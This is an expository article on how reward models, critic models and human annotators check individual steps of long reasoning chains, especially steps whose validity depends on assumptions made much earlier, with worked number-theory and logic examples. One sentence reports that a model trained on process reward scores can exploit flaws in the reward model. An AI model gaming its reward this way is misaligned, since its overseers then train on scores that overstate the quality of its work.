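# Reasoning steps whose validity depends on statements made much earlier

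## What a step checker judges, and why the step alone is not enough

A reasoning chain is an argument in numbered steps, each of which makes a claim based on what came before it. Mathematicians write proofs this way. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, now also answer hard questions by writing out intermediate steps before the answer. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) defines a chain as a sequence of steps s₁, …, sₙ in which the model generates every step conditionally on the steps before it and the last step contains the answer. A step checker is a person or a model that judges whether a single step of a chain is correct.

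*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, includes a problem in which the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. The model's solution lets x be the numerator, infers that the denominator is 3x − 7, writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and works towards x = 14. Whether the denominator is 3x − 7 depends on the line before, which defines x as the numerator. If that line had defined x as the denominator, the claim would be wrong. This dependence is easy to see when the two lines are adjacent, but in a chain of sixty steps the definition may appear much earlier, and the checker has to know that it is there and that it still applies.

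### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

The easiest way to grade a chain of reasoning is to check only its final answer. Outcome supervision trains a model on that signal alone, while process supervision gives feedback on every intermediate step. Both usually rely on a reward model, which scores another model's output to guide training or to pick the best of several attempts. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step for correctness.

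Lightman and colleagues compared process and outcome reward models on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Human labellers supplied about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions, a dataset the team released as PRM800K. A language model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked one solution per problem. The process reward model's pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time, well ahead of the outcome reward model, which did only slightly better than a majority vote among the solutions. Because the two large models had different training sets, the team repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, using the large process reward model instead of people to label the steps, and found the same ordering. Uesato and colleagues had found in 2022 that the two methods led to similar final performance on grade-school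 problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference between the two findings to the amount of supervision.

A right answer is also weak evidence that the steps are right. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the earliest error in 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share that contained a wrong step was 3.5% for grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for MATH, and, at olympiad level, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the 2024 generation wrote these solutions, so the rates may not hold for current models, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts could not agree on them. Still, it is clear enough that a right answer is weaker evidence of correct steps when the problem is harder. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adds that a single wrong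 intermediate step can do damage even when the answer is right, for example when people use the chain for teaching or debugging. Proofs also often have no final answer to check.

### What the checker has in view

A process reward model normally judges step t with the problem and steps 1 to t as its input. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score as

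r_t = σ(f_θ(x, s_{1:t}))

where x is the problem, s_{1:t} is the solution up to and including step t, f_θ is the trained network, and σ is a function that maps the network's output into the range between 0 and 1. Some designs depart from this. BiPRM adds an evaluation that runs from the end of the solution backwards, so that later steps help to assess earlier ones, and the process reward model in *ScalePRM* (2025) receives the whole solution and returns a verdict for every step.

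Some process reward models output the number directly. Others first write a check in words and then give a verdict. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls these generative. In one of the paper's sample checks, the model reviews a solution about the surface area of a block with a small cube cut from one corner. It accepts the third step, that the net change in area is zero, stating that it follows from the second.

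The meaning of the score also varies. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that the step is correct, but notes that some authors use the same name for models that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. These probabilities can differ because a model may make a mistake and recover, so only the probability of correctness measures whether a step follows.

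A critic model is a general language model that a user prompts to find errors in a chain. It has no special training for this. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, list three forms of the task: judge the whole chain, locate the first wrong step, or judge one step from the question and the steps before it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues use the second form.

| Checker | Has in view | Returns |
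|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | Problem and whole solution | One score for the solution |
| Process reward model, usual form | Problem and steps 1 to t | A score for step t |
| Generative process reward model | Problem and steps 1 to t | A written check, then a verdict on step t |
| Critic model in *ProcessBench* | Problem and whole solution in numbered paragraphs | Index of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none |
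| Human labeller for PRM800K | Problem, correct final answer and the model's solution | Positive, negative or neutral label for each step |

Human labellers need the context as much as models do. Under the PRM800K instructions, a step was labelled negative unless it was both correct and "appropriate in context". The *ProcessBench* annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see the full solution, but still hesitated when they did not know the right approach to a problem, so the team also gave them reference solutions.

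In a full-context check, the checker judges a step with the whole preceding chain in view. Models and people normally check steps this way, so an assumption from step 31 is in the input when the checker reaches step 58. However, the usual training does little to direct a model towards that assumption. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), conventional process reward models learn to classify steps one at a time, without modelling the dependencies between one stage of the chain and the next. A label marks step 58 as wrong but doesn't identify the earlier line that makes it wrong.

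These gaps matter more when the checker's scores are used to train a model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on the outputs of a process reward model can exploit systematic flaws in that reward model. A tendency to pass well-phrased steps made under the wrong assumption would be such a flaw.

### Validity as a relation

Step i is valid if its conclusion follows from the working state at i, meaning all the definitions, assumptions and results in force at that point. The same sentence can therefore be valid at one point and invalid at another, because the working state may differ. Steps that fix a definition or open a case change the working state for later steps but infer nothing.

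The scope of an assumption or definition is the part of an argument where it is in force. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives the example of a proof that A → (B → A) holds for any propositions A and B. Line 1 assumes A. Line 2 assumes B, within the context where A is true. Line 3 derives A from line 1. Line 4 concludes B → A and closes the context that line 2 opened. Asserting B would be valid at line 3 but invalid after line 4, because the assumption made in line 2 is no longer in force.

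Definitions in the literature tend to leave out scope. Jacovi and colleagues count a logical step as correct if it follows from the previous steps, and Lee and Hockenmaier also record a looser standard, under which a step passes if it does not contradict the previous steps. Omitting scope does no harm in the main dataset of Jacovi and colleagues, where chains average 3.4 steps, but it causes problems in an argument by cases. There "the previous steps" may include both "p is odd" and "p = 2", and since anything follows from a contradiction, every later step would count as valid. Under the looser standard, the line that opens the second case would count as an error because it contradicts the line that opened the first.

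A premise of a step is an earlier statement that the step needs in order to follow. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as a subset of the prior steps that is enough on its own to verify the step, but no longer enough if any member is removed. In arguments by cases, every premise must also still be in force when the step uses it.

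Validity is also different from truth. Jacovi and colleagues give a chain that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has the larger population. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so their annotators would mark the inference as logically correct. A step is an inherited error if it follows from its premises but at least one of them is false (Mukherjee and colleagues call this an "accumulation error"). Labelling schemes differ on whether to mark such a step as wrong.

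### Completing the square at step 12 and at step 58

Suppose a chain of about sixty steps concerns the polynomial x² + x + 1 modulo a prime p. Working modulo 7, for example, means treating two whole numbers as equal when they differ by a multiple of 7, and the sign ≡ stands for this equality. Four of the steps matter here.

- Step 4 opens Case A: p is an odd prime.
- Step 12 completes the square modulo p. It rewrites x² + x + 1 as (x + h)² + c, with constants h and c, so that x occurs only inside the square.
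- Step 31 ends Case A and opens Case B: p = 2.
- Step 58 completes the square "as in step 12".

Step 12 is valid. Since (x + h)² = x² + 2hx + h², the rewriting works if 2h ≡ 1, and for odd p the number h = (p + 1)/2 has that property. The constant is then c = 1 − h². For p = 7 this gives h = 4, because 2 · 4 = 8 ≡ 1. Expanding (x + 4)² gives x² + 8x + 16 ≡ x² + x + 2, and so

x² + x + 1 ≡ (x + 4)² − 1 (mod 7).

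The right-hand side is zero when x + 4 ≡ 1 or x + 4 ≡ 6, so the roots are x ≡ 4 and x ≡ 2. Substitution confirms both, since 2² + 2 + 1 = 7 and 4² + 4 + 1 = 21 are multiples of 7. The polynomial can be written in this form even when it has no roots. Modulo 5 it is (x + 3)² + 2, which is never zero, because a root would need a square equal to 3 and the squares modulo 5 are 0, 1 and 4.

Completing the square fails at the first step modulo 2. Since 2h ≡ 0 for every h, (x + h)² ≡ x² + h² has no x term, so no choice of h and c can produce x² + x + 1. *General Quadratic Congruences*, a section of an online number theory textbook, explains that, in general, completing the square for ax² + bx + c modulo n involves multiplying by the inverse of 2a, so 2a must have an inverse, "more or less requiring that n is odd".

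The error in step 58 can carry over into later steps. Modulo 2, the only residues are 0 and 1, and both are squares. A step 59 could therefore argue that (x + h)² ≡ −c has a solution for every c, and hence that x² + x + 1 has a root modulo 2. This polynomial has no root modulo 2, since its value is 1 at x = 0 and 3 ≡ 1 at x = 1. Step 59 follows from step 58, so its false conclusion is an inherited error.

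Step 58 reads well because it uses a standard technique and cites a step that exists, is correct, and can be used the way step 58 uses it. The same sentence would be a harmless repetition anywhere between steps 13 and 30. It is wrong at step 58 only because of step 31, which is 27 steps back and which step 58 does not mention. The step it cites is 46 steps back and depends on the assumption in step 4. A step's dependency distance is the number of steps between it and the earliest statement its validity depends on. Step 58 depends on step 4 through the step it cites, so its dependency distance is 54.

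A checker's conclusion depends on which of these lines it is given. Mukherjee and colleagues test for mathematical errors by giving a model only the step itself, and step 58 shows no error on its own. They test for logical consistency with a premise-only check, which gives the model the step and only the premises selected for it. Step 58 still passes if step 12 is the only premise selected, but if step 31 is included, a line of algebra exposes the error. A full-context check includes step 31 as one of 57 earlier steps.

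### Finding the statement and applying it

Any checker, human or model, therefore has to find the earlier statement that matters and then apply it. Mukherjee and colleagues divide their experiments similarly, testing whether language models can identify the premises of a step and then whether they identify errors more faithfully when they have those premises.

In the example, the line "p = 2" is hard to find because step 58 refers instead to step 12, where the algebra is correct but relies on a different assumption. The line also has no words in common with the step it invalidates. It is hard to apply because completing the square is valid in almost every setting. A checker may note that p = 2 and still accept the step, since the error appears only when someone expands the square and looks at the coefficient 2h.

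Accuracy alone does not distinguish these failures, even when it falls as chains grow longer. To tell them apart, one can place step 31 next to step 58 and ask the checker again. If it now rejects step 58, it had failed to find the assumption. If it still accepts the step, a better search through the chain would not have helped.

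## The ways a step can depend on something said long before

How hard it is to find the earlier statement depends on its type and on whether the later step mentions it. Definitions, case assumptions, constants and lemmas lead to different kinds of errors, which different tests detect. Many of these errors are mistakes about whether an assumption is in force at a given line, and logicians have had an exact way to record that since 1934.

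### How a proof opens and closes an assumption

In 1934, Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently described natural deduction, a style of formal proof that uses temporary assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) presents Jaśkowski's version, which uses boxes. To introduce an assumption A, the writer opens a box and puts A on its first line. Everything that follows from A stays inside the box. If the last line in the box is X, the writer may close the box and write "if A then X" on the next line outside. This discharges the assumption, because the new line holds whether or not A is true. From then on, no line inside the box may justify a line outside it. A proof by contradiction works similarly, except that the box contains two contradictory lines and the line outside is the negation of A.

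Patrick Suppes's 1957 textbook dropped the boxes and instead listed beside each line the numbers of the assumptions it depends on. The following proof is in his style. The sign → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

| Line | Statement | Rests on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (p → q) ∧ (¬r → ¬q) | 1 | Assumption |
| 2 | p | 2 | Assumption |
| 3 | p → q | 1 | Line 1 |
| 4 | q | 1, 2 | Lines 2 and 3 |
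| 5 | ¬r → ¬q | 1 | Line 1 |
| 6 | ¬r | 6 | Assumption |
| 7 | ¬q | 1, 6 | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | q ∧ ¬q | 1, 2, 6 | Lines 4 and 7 |
| 9 | ¬¬r | 1, 2 | Lines 6 and 8, discharging 6 |
| 10 | r | 1, 2 | Line 9 |
| 11 | p → r | 1 | Lines 2 and 10, discharging 2 |
| 12 | ((p → q) ∧ (¬r → ¬q)) → (p → r) | none | Lines 1 and 11, discharging 1 |

Line 8 is a contradiction, so the three assumptions behind it cannot all be true. Line 9 therefore rejects ¬r and drops 6 from its list of assumptions. Line 7 is still on the page, but it holds only under ¬r. Any later line that used line 7 would have 6 in its list again, so a reader could see that it was not proved outright.

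The notation Γ ⊢ φ combines the list and the statement. It means that φ follows from the assumptions in Γ, so line 10 becomes (p → q) ∧ (¬r → ¬q), p ⊢ r. The rule for discharging an assumption is then

from Γ, φ ⊢ ψ, infer Γ ⊢ φ → ψ.

A step with two premises takes over the assumptions of both:

from Γ ⊢ φ → ψ and Δ ⊢ φ, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ ψ.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that rules that simply turn some sentences into others cannot represent this kind of reasoning. Reasoning from a hypothesis, proofs by contradiction, and arguments that begin "consider an arbitrary x" all need a notion of assumption scope. Many of the synthetic logic datasets they survey contain only the simpler rules, so a high score on one of these is little evidence that a model keeps track of scope.

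Ordinary mathematical prose has neither boxes nor lists, and readers have to infer the scope from phrases such as "suppose that" and "in this case". Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, adapts the notation to such prose. A step with conclusion aᵢ is valid if

Γᵢ ∪ Σᵢ ⊢_{Tᵢ} aᵢ

where Γᵢ contains statements from the proof itself, Σᵢ contains results from outside it, and Tᵢ contains the trivial rules that nobody would bother to write down. The statements in Γᵢ may be explicit or implicit, but they must be in force at step i.

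### Symbols, assumptions and standing conditions

A step can go wrong because a symbol no longer means what it did. Suppose step 3 of a chain defines log as the logarithm to base 2, so that log 8 = 3, and step 50 gives the derivative of log x as 1/x. That is the derivative of the natural logarithm; for base 2 it is 1/(x ln 2). The chain never redefined log, but step 50 uses it in its more common sense. An explicit redefinition can also lead to an error. If n is the number of guests at step 2 and the number of handshakes from step 30 onwards, a later step that gives the number of handshakes as n(n − 1)/2 is wrong, because that formula needs n to be the number of guests. A reader can find either error by replacing the symbol with its current definition and rereading the step.

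A step can be invalid because it uses a case assumption after that case has ended. A proof about a whole number n might treat even and odd n separately and write n = 2k in the even case. If a step after both cases treats n/2 as a whole number, it wrongly assumes that n is even. Suppes's lists would reveal the error, because the step would depend on "n is even" when that assumption is no longer open.

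The opposite mistake is to ignore an assumption that is still in force. In a case where x < 0, a step might replace √(x²) with x. The correct value is −x, as x = −3 shows. The step was already invalid before x < 0 was assumed, because adding an assumption never invalidates a valid derivation (if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ, A ⊢ φ). It needed x ≥ 0, which the chain had never established, and under the case assumption the unjustified result is also false. Trying a value that the case allows reveals the error.

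Generalising from an arbitrary object depends more on which assumptions are open. The move from "a has this property" to "everything has this property" is valid only if no open assumption mentions a. Someone who has supposed that a is even can prove that a² is even, but cannot conclude that all squares are even. Checking the step means looking for a in every open assumption. In a long proof this takes time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

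Some conditions stay in force for a whole argument, which makes them easy to forget. Suppose a chain begins by assuming that b is not zero and solves bx = a as x = a/b. If step 45 then uses this formula for every b, it is wrong at b = 0, where the equation has no solution unless a is also 0. Substituting b = 0 exposes the error. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, had ten models write proofs for 200 problems and sorted the faults into ten types. One type is neglecting boundaries, as in a proof that √x is differentiable on the interval from 0 to 1 without a check at x = 0. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) also lists proofs that omit or contradict a given constraint, and classifies this as hallucination.

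"Without loss of generality" introduces a standing condition that is harder to test. Take a claim about two whole numbers a and b, one even and one odd, that play the same role. Step 3 assumes without loss of generality that a < b, which is harmless because the names can be swapped. Step 40 assumes without loss of generality that a is even, which would also be harmless on its own. Together, the two assumptions leave out every pair whose smaller number is odd, such as 3 and 4. The names can no longer be swapped at step 40, because step 3 made a the smaller number. The test is to exchange a and b just before step 40 and check whether everything assumed so far still holds, which fails here because a would then be larger than b.

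### Constants and the order of choice

A constant can also depend on whatever the argument chose before introducing it. Suppose a chain tries to prove that a number a is zero by showing that |a| ≤ Cε for every ε > 0. This works if the chain fixes C before it considers any ε, because Cε can then be made arbitrarily small. But suppose step 6 fixes C, an estimate at step 40 needs C ≥ 1/ε, and the chain "enlarges C if necessary". Now C depends on ε and Cε is at least 1, so the inequality allows a = 1, even though it looks the same as before. Writing C(ε) for any constant chosen after ε makes the problem visible.

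The chain proved that for every ε there is a C, but it needed a single C that works for every ε. The first does not imply the second, just as everyone having a mother does not mean that one person is everyone's mother. Swapping a limit and an integral without proving uniform convergence, an example from Guo and colleagues, can be the same mistake. Uniform convergence requires a single threshold that works for every x, while pointwise convergence lets the threshold depend on x.

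Logicians have also found these dependencies hard to track. Some textbooks let a proof name an object known to exist and later generalise from a named object. Without restrictions, these two rules lead from "something is A" to "everything is A" in two steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving Copi's 1954 textbook went through several editions with different incorrect systems before the restrictions were right. In 1985 Kit Fine gave a simple procedure for checking the restrictions with diagrams of how the chosen names depend on one another.

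### Earlier results and arguments used again

A lemma is often recalled as stronger than what was proved. Suppose step 15 proves that a sequence has a convergent subsequence, and step 50 begins "since the sequence converges, by step 15". The sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, … has convergent subsequences but does not converge. Other errors of this kind include dropping a hypothesis, turning "at most" into "exactly", and reversing an implication. One can test for all of them by copying the earlier statement word for word into the later step and checking whether the step still follows.

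The fault is also a concern in research-level proofs. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google Research in which language models write long proofs in sections and then look for faults in them. A final check covers the whole proof because, according to the paper, sections that look plausible individually may not add up to a proof. A section may use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, notation or definitions may change between sections, or the proof may omit a case. The check also looks for claims that an earlier review disputed or accepted only conditionally, but that the finished proof uses without comment.

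A step justified "by the same argument" depends on an earlier method instead of an earlier result. The usual proof that √2 is irrational supposes that √2 = a/b in lowest terms, so a² = 2b². Then 2 divides a², and so 2 divides a. Writing a = 2c gives b² = 2c², so 2 divides b as well, which contradicts the assumption of lowest terms. The same argument works for √3 but not for √4, which is rational. When the argument is written out with 4 in place of 2, the first line to fail is "4 divides a², and so 4 divides a", since a = 2 is a counterexample. The original line is valid because 2 is prime.

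This fault is harder to check for than a strengthened lemma. A lemma's statement lists its conditions, so a checker can compare the later use with it. But an argument's conditions are spread over its lines, and some may be unstated, such as the fact that 2 is prime. The completing-the-square error at step 58 has the same cause, since the method of step 12 needed an odd p.

### Cases that leave something out

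Suppose a proof about all primes has one case for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and another for those that leave remainder 3. Every line in both cases may be correct, but the proof does not cover the prime 2. If the text ends after the second case without stating a conclusion, it contains no false step.

In natural deduction, concluding C by cases requires a derivation of C from A, a derivation of C from B, and the statement "A or B" itself. Informal proofs usually leave out "A or B" because the cases seem to cover everything. A good way to check that they do is to write the statement on its own line and try to prove it. For example, "Every prime leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4" is false because 2 is prime. Another test is to look for an object that fits none of the cases. Guo and colleagues give the example of a proof that divides functions into those that are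 always positive, always zero and always negative, which leaves out every function that changes sign. They also treat overlapping cases as an error. Overlap matters when the cases are used to count something, but proof by cases allows it.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses the heading "Incomplete Argument" for proofs that omit cases, boundary conditions or key derivations. Its example is a proof that takes limits at two points without checking that the distribution function is continuous there. The benchmark groups this fault with errors in a proof's structure, separately from false assertions and wrong calculations. That seems right for missing cases too, because a checker that looks only for false lines will not find them. If the first case opens at step 4 and the last ends at step 60, the checker needs to remember the full list of cases to notice that one is missing.

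### Announced and unannounced dependences

A dependence is announced if the step mentions the earlier statement, as in "by step 12" or "by the lemma". It is unannounced if the step should have respected an earlier statement but does not mention it. Most of the faults above involve both kinds of dependence.

| Depends on | The later step usually mentions | It usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A definition | The symbol | Which definition is in force |
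| A case assumption | At most a result proved in that case | Whether the case is still open |
| A standing condition | Nothing | The condition |
| The order of choices | The constant | What the chain had chosen before it |
| An earlier result | The result | Its exact wording and hypotheses |
| An earlier argument | The argument | The conditions under which it worked |
| A division into cases | The individual cases | The claim that they cover everything |

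Unannounced dependences should be harder to check, mainly because nothing in the step points back to the earlier statement. If a step cites step 12, the checker can compare the two, but if it cites nothing, any earlier line might matter. A chain of 60 steps has 1,770 pairs of an earlier and a later step, and the number grows roughly with the square of the length. The checker also cannot tell when to stop, because after reading 57 earlier lines and noticing no conflict, they may still have missed one.

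Everyday plans have the same problem. A dinner plan might list one guest's nut allergy on its second line and a marzipan cake on its thirtieth, with nothing on the thirtieth line that refers to the guest.

Some steps, however, carry a clue to what they need even though they cite nothing. When a step divides by b, a checker should ask whether b can be zero, and can then search for a condition that rules it out. The second "without loss of generality" in the example of a and b gives less of a clue, because it looks ordinary to a checker who doesn't remember the first. Citations can also mislead, as the reference to step 12 does in the completing-the-square example.

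Formal languages remove much of this difficulty by making writers state what each step uses. In the main language of ProofGrid, a benchmark by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, every rule application lists the formulas it relies on, and braces mark where an assumption's scope begins and ends. A program checks whether each listed formula is available at that step. On the simplest proof-writing task, the two best of 24 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote correct proofs for 99% of the problems when the program ignored minor slips, and for 93% and 92% respectively when it did not. These models can evidently keep track of scope in short proofs that spell out every dependence. But 90% of the problems have a correct proof of at most 36 lines, so the result doesn't show how well the models would do in longer or less explicit arguments.

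The same work found that models often write an invalid inference in a proof but reject it when given it alone. This suggests that they have learned the rule but misapply it in the longer text. It does not prove that distance is the cause, because writing a proof and judging an inference are different tasks.

Sometimes a step depends on a statement that is not in the text. Sun describes a valid proof about a subgroup of a real semi-simple Lie group, a type of continuous symmetry group. Experts in that field assume such a subgroup is linear, meaning roughly that its elements can be represented by matrices, and the proof needs this property without stating it. Sun's checking agent had no information about this convention and declined to add the assumption, so it could not verify the proof, and rereading the text would not have supplied the missing condition.

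### Stories that contradict their own facts

Stories are a good test of unannounced dependences because they don't usually mark which earlier passages a later one depends on. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) studied whether language models could detect plot holes, particularly continuity errors, where a story contradicts a fact it has established. They define a statement as a continuity error if its negation follows from everything else that is true in the story. In practice, a reader also needs common sense and knowledge of the world to see that the negation follows.

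To make a story with such an error, they used a language model to pick a fact from the first act and rewrite the story with that fact negated. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people judged each result, and the team kept a story only if most of the judges agreed that the error was genuine. The benchmark has 207 of these stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words.

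Nine undergraduates studying English judged a sample of 50 stories between them and were right 76% of the time about whether a story contained an error. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched them, while several others did little better than chance. On a second set of longer stories, averaging 2,703 words, OpenAI's o1 had the best accuracy, at 61%. When models also had to identify the contradictory passages, o1 scored 0.53, barely more than the 0.51 a program would get by always answering "no error". All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't show how well current systems would do. Length may not be the only cause of the drop on longer stories, because the longer set consists entirely of fairy tales and one of the researchers checked two thirds of it alone.

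The most important result for step checking is that a simpler program, which compared the sentences of each story in pairs to look for contradictions, had an accuracy of 53% and scored 0.04 for locating the error. Ahuja and colleagues explain that two sentences can seem contradictory in isolation even though the story makes them consistent. In one of their fairy tales, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. When Claude 3.5 Haiku summarised the tale, it left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince while asleep. The dragon's sleep is like a case assumption in a proof because it holds for only part of the text. A checker that compares only the sleep and the chase cannot determine whether the sleep has ended.

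## Which step is marked wrong when the fault lies between two steps

When two steps conflict, either one may be wrong. In the completing-the-square example, step 58 conflicts with step 31, and the later step is wrong because it uses a method that fails when p = 2, a case the proof needs. In the logarithm example, step 3 defines log to base 2, but step 50 gives the derivative of log x as 1/x. If the problem meant the natural logarithm, the original mistake is the choice of base in step 3, but someone who saw only those two steps could not tell.

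A labeller also has to decide how to mark the steps after an error. Datasets follow different conventions, so the same step can be marked correct in one and wrong in another.

### Four conventions

The simplest convention is to mark only the first error. Lightman and colleagues trained their process reward models using labels only up to the first incorrect step. They said this kept the comparison with outcome supervision simple, since for a flawed solution both kinds of feedback show that there is a mistake, and process supervision adds only its location. They also said it limited the labelling work, because when a problem has no easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake.

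Zheng and colleagues chose the same convention for ProcessBench because they considered the correctness of later steps debatable. If step k finds x = 2 when the right value is 3, later steps may follow the rules of algebra but still use the wrong x. Annotators often disagreed even about the first error. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that stayed in the dataset, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%, compared with 80.1% of the correct solutions. The annotators did not have to record the type of error, so the data do not show how often they disagreed because a fault lay between two steps.

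*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) marks a step wrong if it contains a mistake or depends on an earlier mistake. Its guidelines give the example of a solution that claims 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps are marked wrong, even though 3 + 5 is 8. Some graders would give credit for the second step, a practice known as "error carried forward", but the guidelines forbid it.

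Mukherjee and colleagues give inherited errors a label of their own, which keeps them apart from new mistakes.

REVEAL, a dataset by Jacovi and colleagues, contains in its main part 1,002 chains, with 3,360 steps, that three language models wrote in answer to 704 questions requiring general knowledge, knowledge of sport or numerical estimates. The dataset leaves the logical correctness of a logical step undefined if it follows a logically incorrect one. Steps that follow a false fact, such as the wrong population for Texas, keep their labels, so a step that inherits the error can count as correct. Annotators still agreed only modestly on logical steps, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

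The table applies the four conventions to the end of the completing-the-square chain, with two steps added. Step 60 is the true statement that 3 ≡ 1 modulo 2, which uses neither step 58 nor step 59. In step 61, substituting x = 0 and x = 1 gives 1 both times, so the conclusion is that there is no root after all.

| Step | First error only | Wrong if it rests on an error | Separate label for inherited errors | Undefined after a logical error |
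|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31: assume p = 2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Not an inference |
| 58: complete the square | Wrong | Wrong | New error | Wrong |
| 59: so there is a root | No label | Wrong | Inherited error | Undefined |
| 60: 3 ≡ 1 | No label | Correct | Correct | Undefined |
| 61: no root after all | No label | Correct | Correct | Undefined |

The last column takes "follows" to mean "comes after". If it means "derives from", steps 60 and 61 would be correct.

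All four conventions mark step 58 as wrong, because step 31 was not wrong when it appeared. A reader learns of the conflict with step 31 only if the annotator adds an explanation, as REVEAL's annotators did for every label.

### How annotators labelled the proofs in Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems that didn't need a picture from ten sets of competition questions made public in 2024 or later, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, divided into steps, without web search or code. After the team removed unsuitable solutions, such as those with a few long, dense steps, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. Of these solutions, 78.5% were for open-ended problems, so a checker could not rely on knowing the final answer.

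The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, had the official solution available when they labelled each step. Each solution then went through three rounds of review. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63. The annotators judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. One early error can make every step after it wrong, so there were fewer than 780 separate mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

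When a step uses a theorem or an earlier result, the guidelines require the annotator to check that its assumptions hold and that the step states and applies its conclusion correctly. The guidelines call an argument "hand-wavy" if it claims that a new result follows by reasoning similar to that for an earlier one, as in "Case 2 follows by a similar argument to Case 1". An annotator may accept such a step only after checking that the new situation meets the assumptions of the earlier result and that the earlier reasoning applies to it. Step 58 is a step of this kind. It completes the square "as in step 12", but its situation does not meet the assumptions of step 12, which remains correct.

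A missing case leaves the annotator with no step to mark. If the proof as a whole omits a case, the annotator marks its last step. If the proof of an intermediate result omits one, the annotator marks the step that states the result, along with everything that depends on it. The guidelines describe a proof about all real numbers that has one case for positive numbers and another for negative numbers, but in the positive case proves the claim only for whole numbers. The conclusion of the positive case is then wrong. (The two cases also leave out zero, so by the same guidelines the last step of the proof should be wrong too.)

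Pandit and colleagues gave the annotators and the tested models slightly different instructions. Annotators had to check that a step follows from earlier ones, but the models' prompt describes a correct step as "logically consistent with all previous steps". Taken literally, this makes step 31 wrong for opening a new case, and so does the looser standard that Lee and Hockenmaier record. A capable model would probably not read the prompt that way, but the prompt does not explain when an assumption stops applying.

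### How well models found the errors

The team tested 29 critic models and process reward models. The table shows the share of correct steps that each of six models accepted and the share of wrong steps that it rejected. The last column gives scores for a separate task, naming the first wrong step. Each score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on correct solutions and on flawed ones, so a model that accepts everything scores 0.

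| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Score for naming the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 2.5 |

Weak critic models failed by accepting almost every step. GPT-5 caught 79% of the errors, with an implied precision of about 91%. Llama's implied precision was about 82%, but it flagged so few steps that it missed nine in ten errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, had scored 78.3 for identifying the first error on ProcessBench, more than twice its score here.

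Longer reasoning helped gpt-oss-120B, raising the harmonic mean of its two step-level rates from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. But a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than one quick check. Pandit and colleagues suggest this is because a checker has to work through the steps in order, so several quick checks cannot replace a careful one.

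ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted some faulty steps in other models' solutions. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a number as m + β and dealt with odd m and β of at least 2/3, but ignored even m with β below 1/3. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The first solution misses a case and the second uses an earlier result as if it were stronger than it was, so both contain errors about what the argument has established so far.

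Solutions in Hard2Verify average only 9.3 steps, so the benchmark cannot show how a checker would handle a conflict between statements 27 steps apart. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Chains that correct themselves

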